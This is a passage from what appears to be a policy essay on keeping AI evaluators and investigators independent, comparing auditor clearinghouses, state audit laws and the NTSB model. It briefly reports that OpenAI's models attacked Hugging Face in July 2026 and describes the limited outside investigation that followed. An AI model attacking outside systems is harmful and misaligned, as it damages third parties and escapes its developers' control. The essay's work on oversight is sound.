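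The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) similarly proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them neutrally. Its main weakness is that companies would choose whether to pay the fees. A developer that couldn't choose its auditor could still threaten to leave, which would give the clearinghouse the same reason to avoid offending it that a single evaluator has today. But an opt-in scheme could start sooner, and companies might join if customers or insurers demanded it.

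Existing laws fall well short of neutral assignment. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers by financially independent auditors, but the developers will hire the auditors. California passed a law in September 2026 to designate verification organizations, but it doesn't require anyone to use one. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five such organizations.

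A compulsory fund would need institutions that mostly don't exist yet, and building them could take years. It could also be captured, because if three or four companies paid most of the fees, their complaints would carry weight even without a vote. Some of the proposal's authors also work for Humane Intelligence, the evaluation company that helped NIST run its unpublished 2024 exercise, and a guaranteed market would probably benefit companies like theirs. That interest doesn't make their argument wrong, and the evidence from Gujarat predates it.

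Government evaluators already have public budgets, so this safeguard matters less to them. They need protection from ministers more than from customers. Funding fixed for several years would help, because a minister could not easily cut it after an embarrassing report.

### An investigator with no rules to defend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which criticized the FAA over the Washington collision, doesn't write aviation rules or issue licenses, so it rarely has to condemn its own earlier decisions. The Transportation Department must answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days. It can refuse, but it has to do so openly. This helps check drift in response, which often consists of letting a warning go unanswered.

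The NTSB has limits as a model. It usually arrives after people have died, and it depends on manufacturers and airlines for some technical help. Its independence is also less secure than its members' fixed terms suggest. President Trump dismissed one member, Alvin Brown, in 2025, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have newly constrained the independence of federal agencies in general.

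AI has had one investigation of roughly this kind. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined the models' behavior at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but agreed to extend it to six days so the investigators could fill gaps in their early drafts. But according to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

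Air accident investigators can take control of the wreckage and the flight recorders without asking the airline. An AI investigator would need similar authority to make a developer preserve its logs and the exact version of the model, as well as enough computing power to run the model again.

It should also examine near misses. AISI's incident in July would have been a good case for an outside investigator. AISI was open about what happened, but it chose which questions to ask about its own security and judged for itself whether the earlier alert should have prompted stronger precautions.

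An investigator could also choose a few of the evaluator's decisions at random each year, including ones that turned out well, and compare the evidence staff had with what they reported and did. This would cost much less than a full accident inquiry and would supply the random sample of warnings that such inquiries don't collect.
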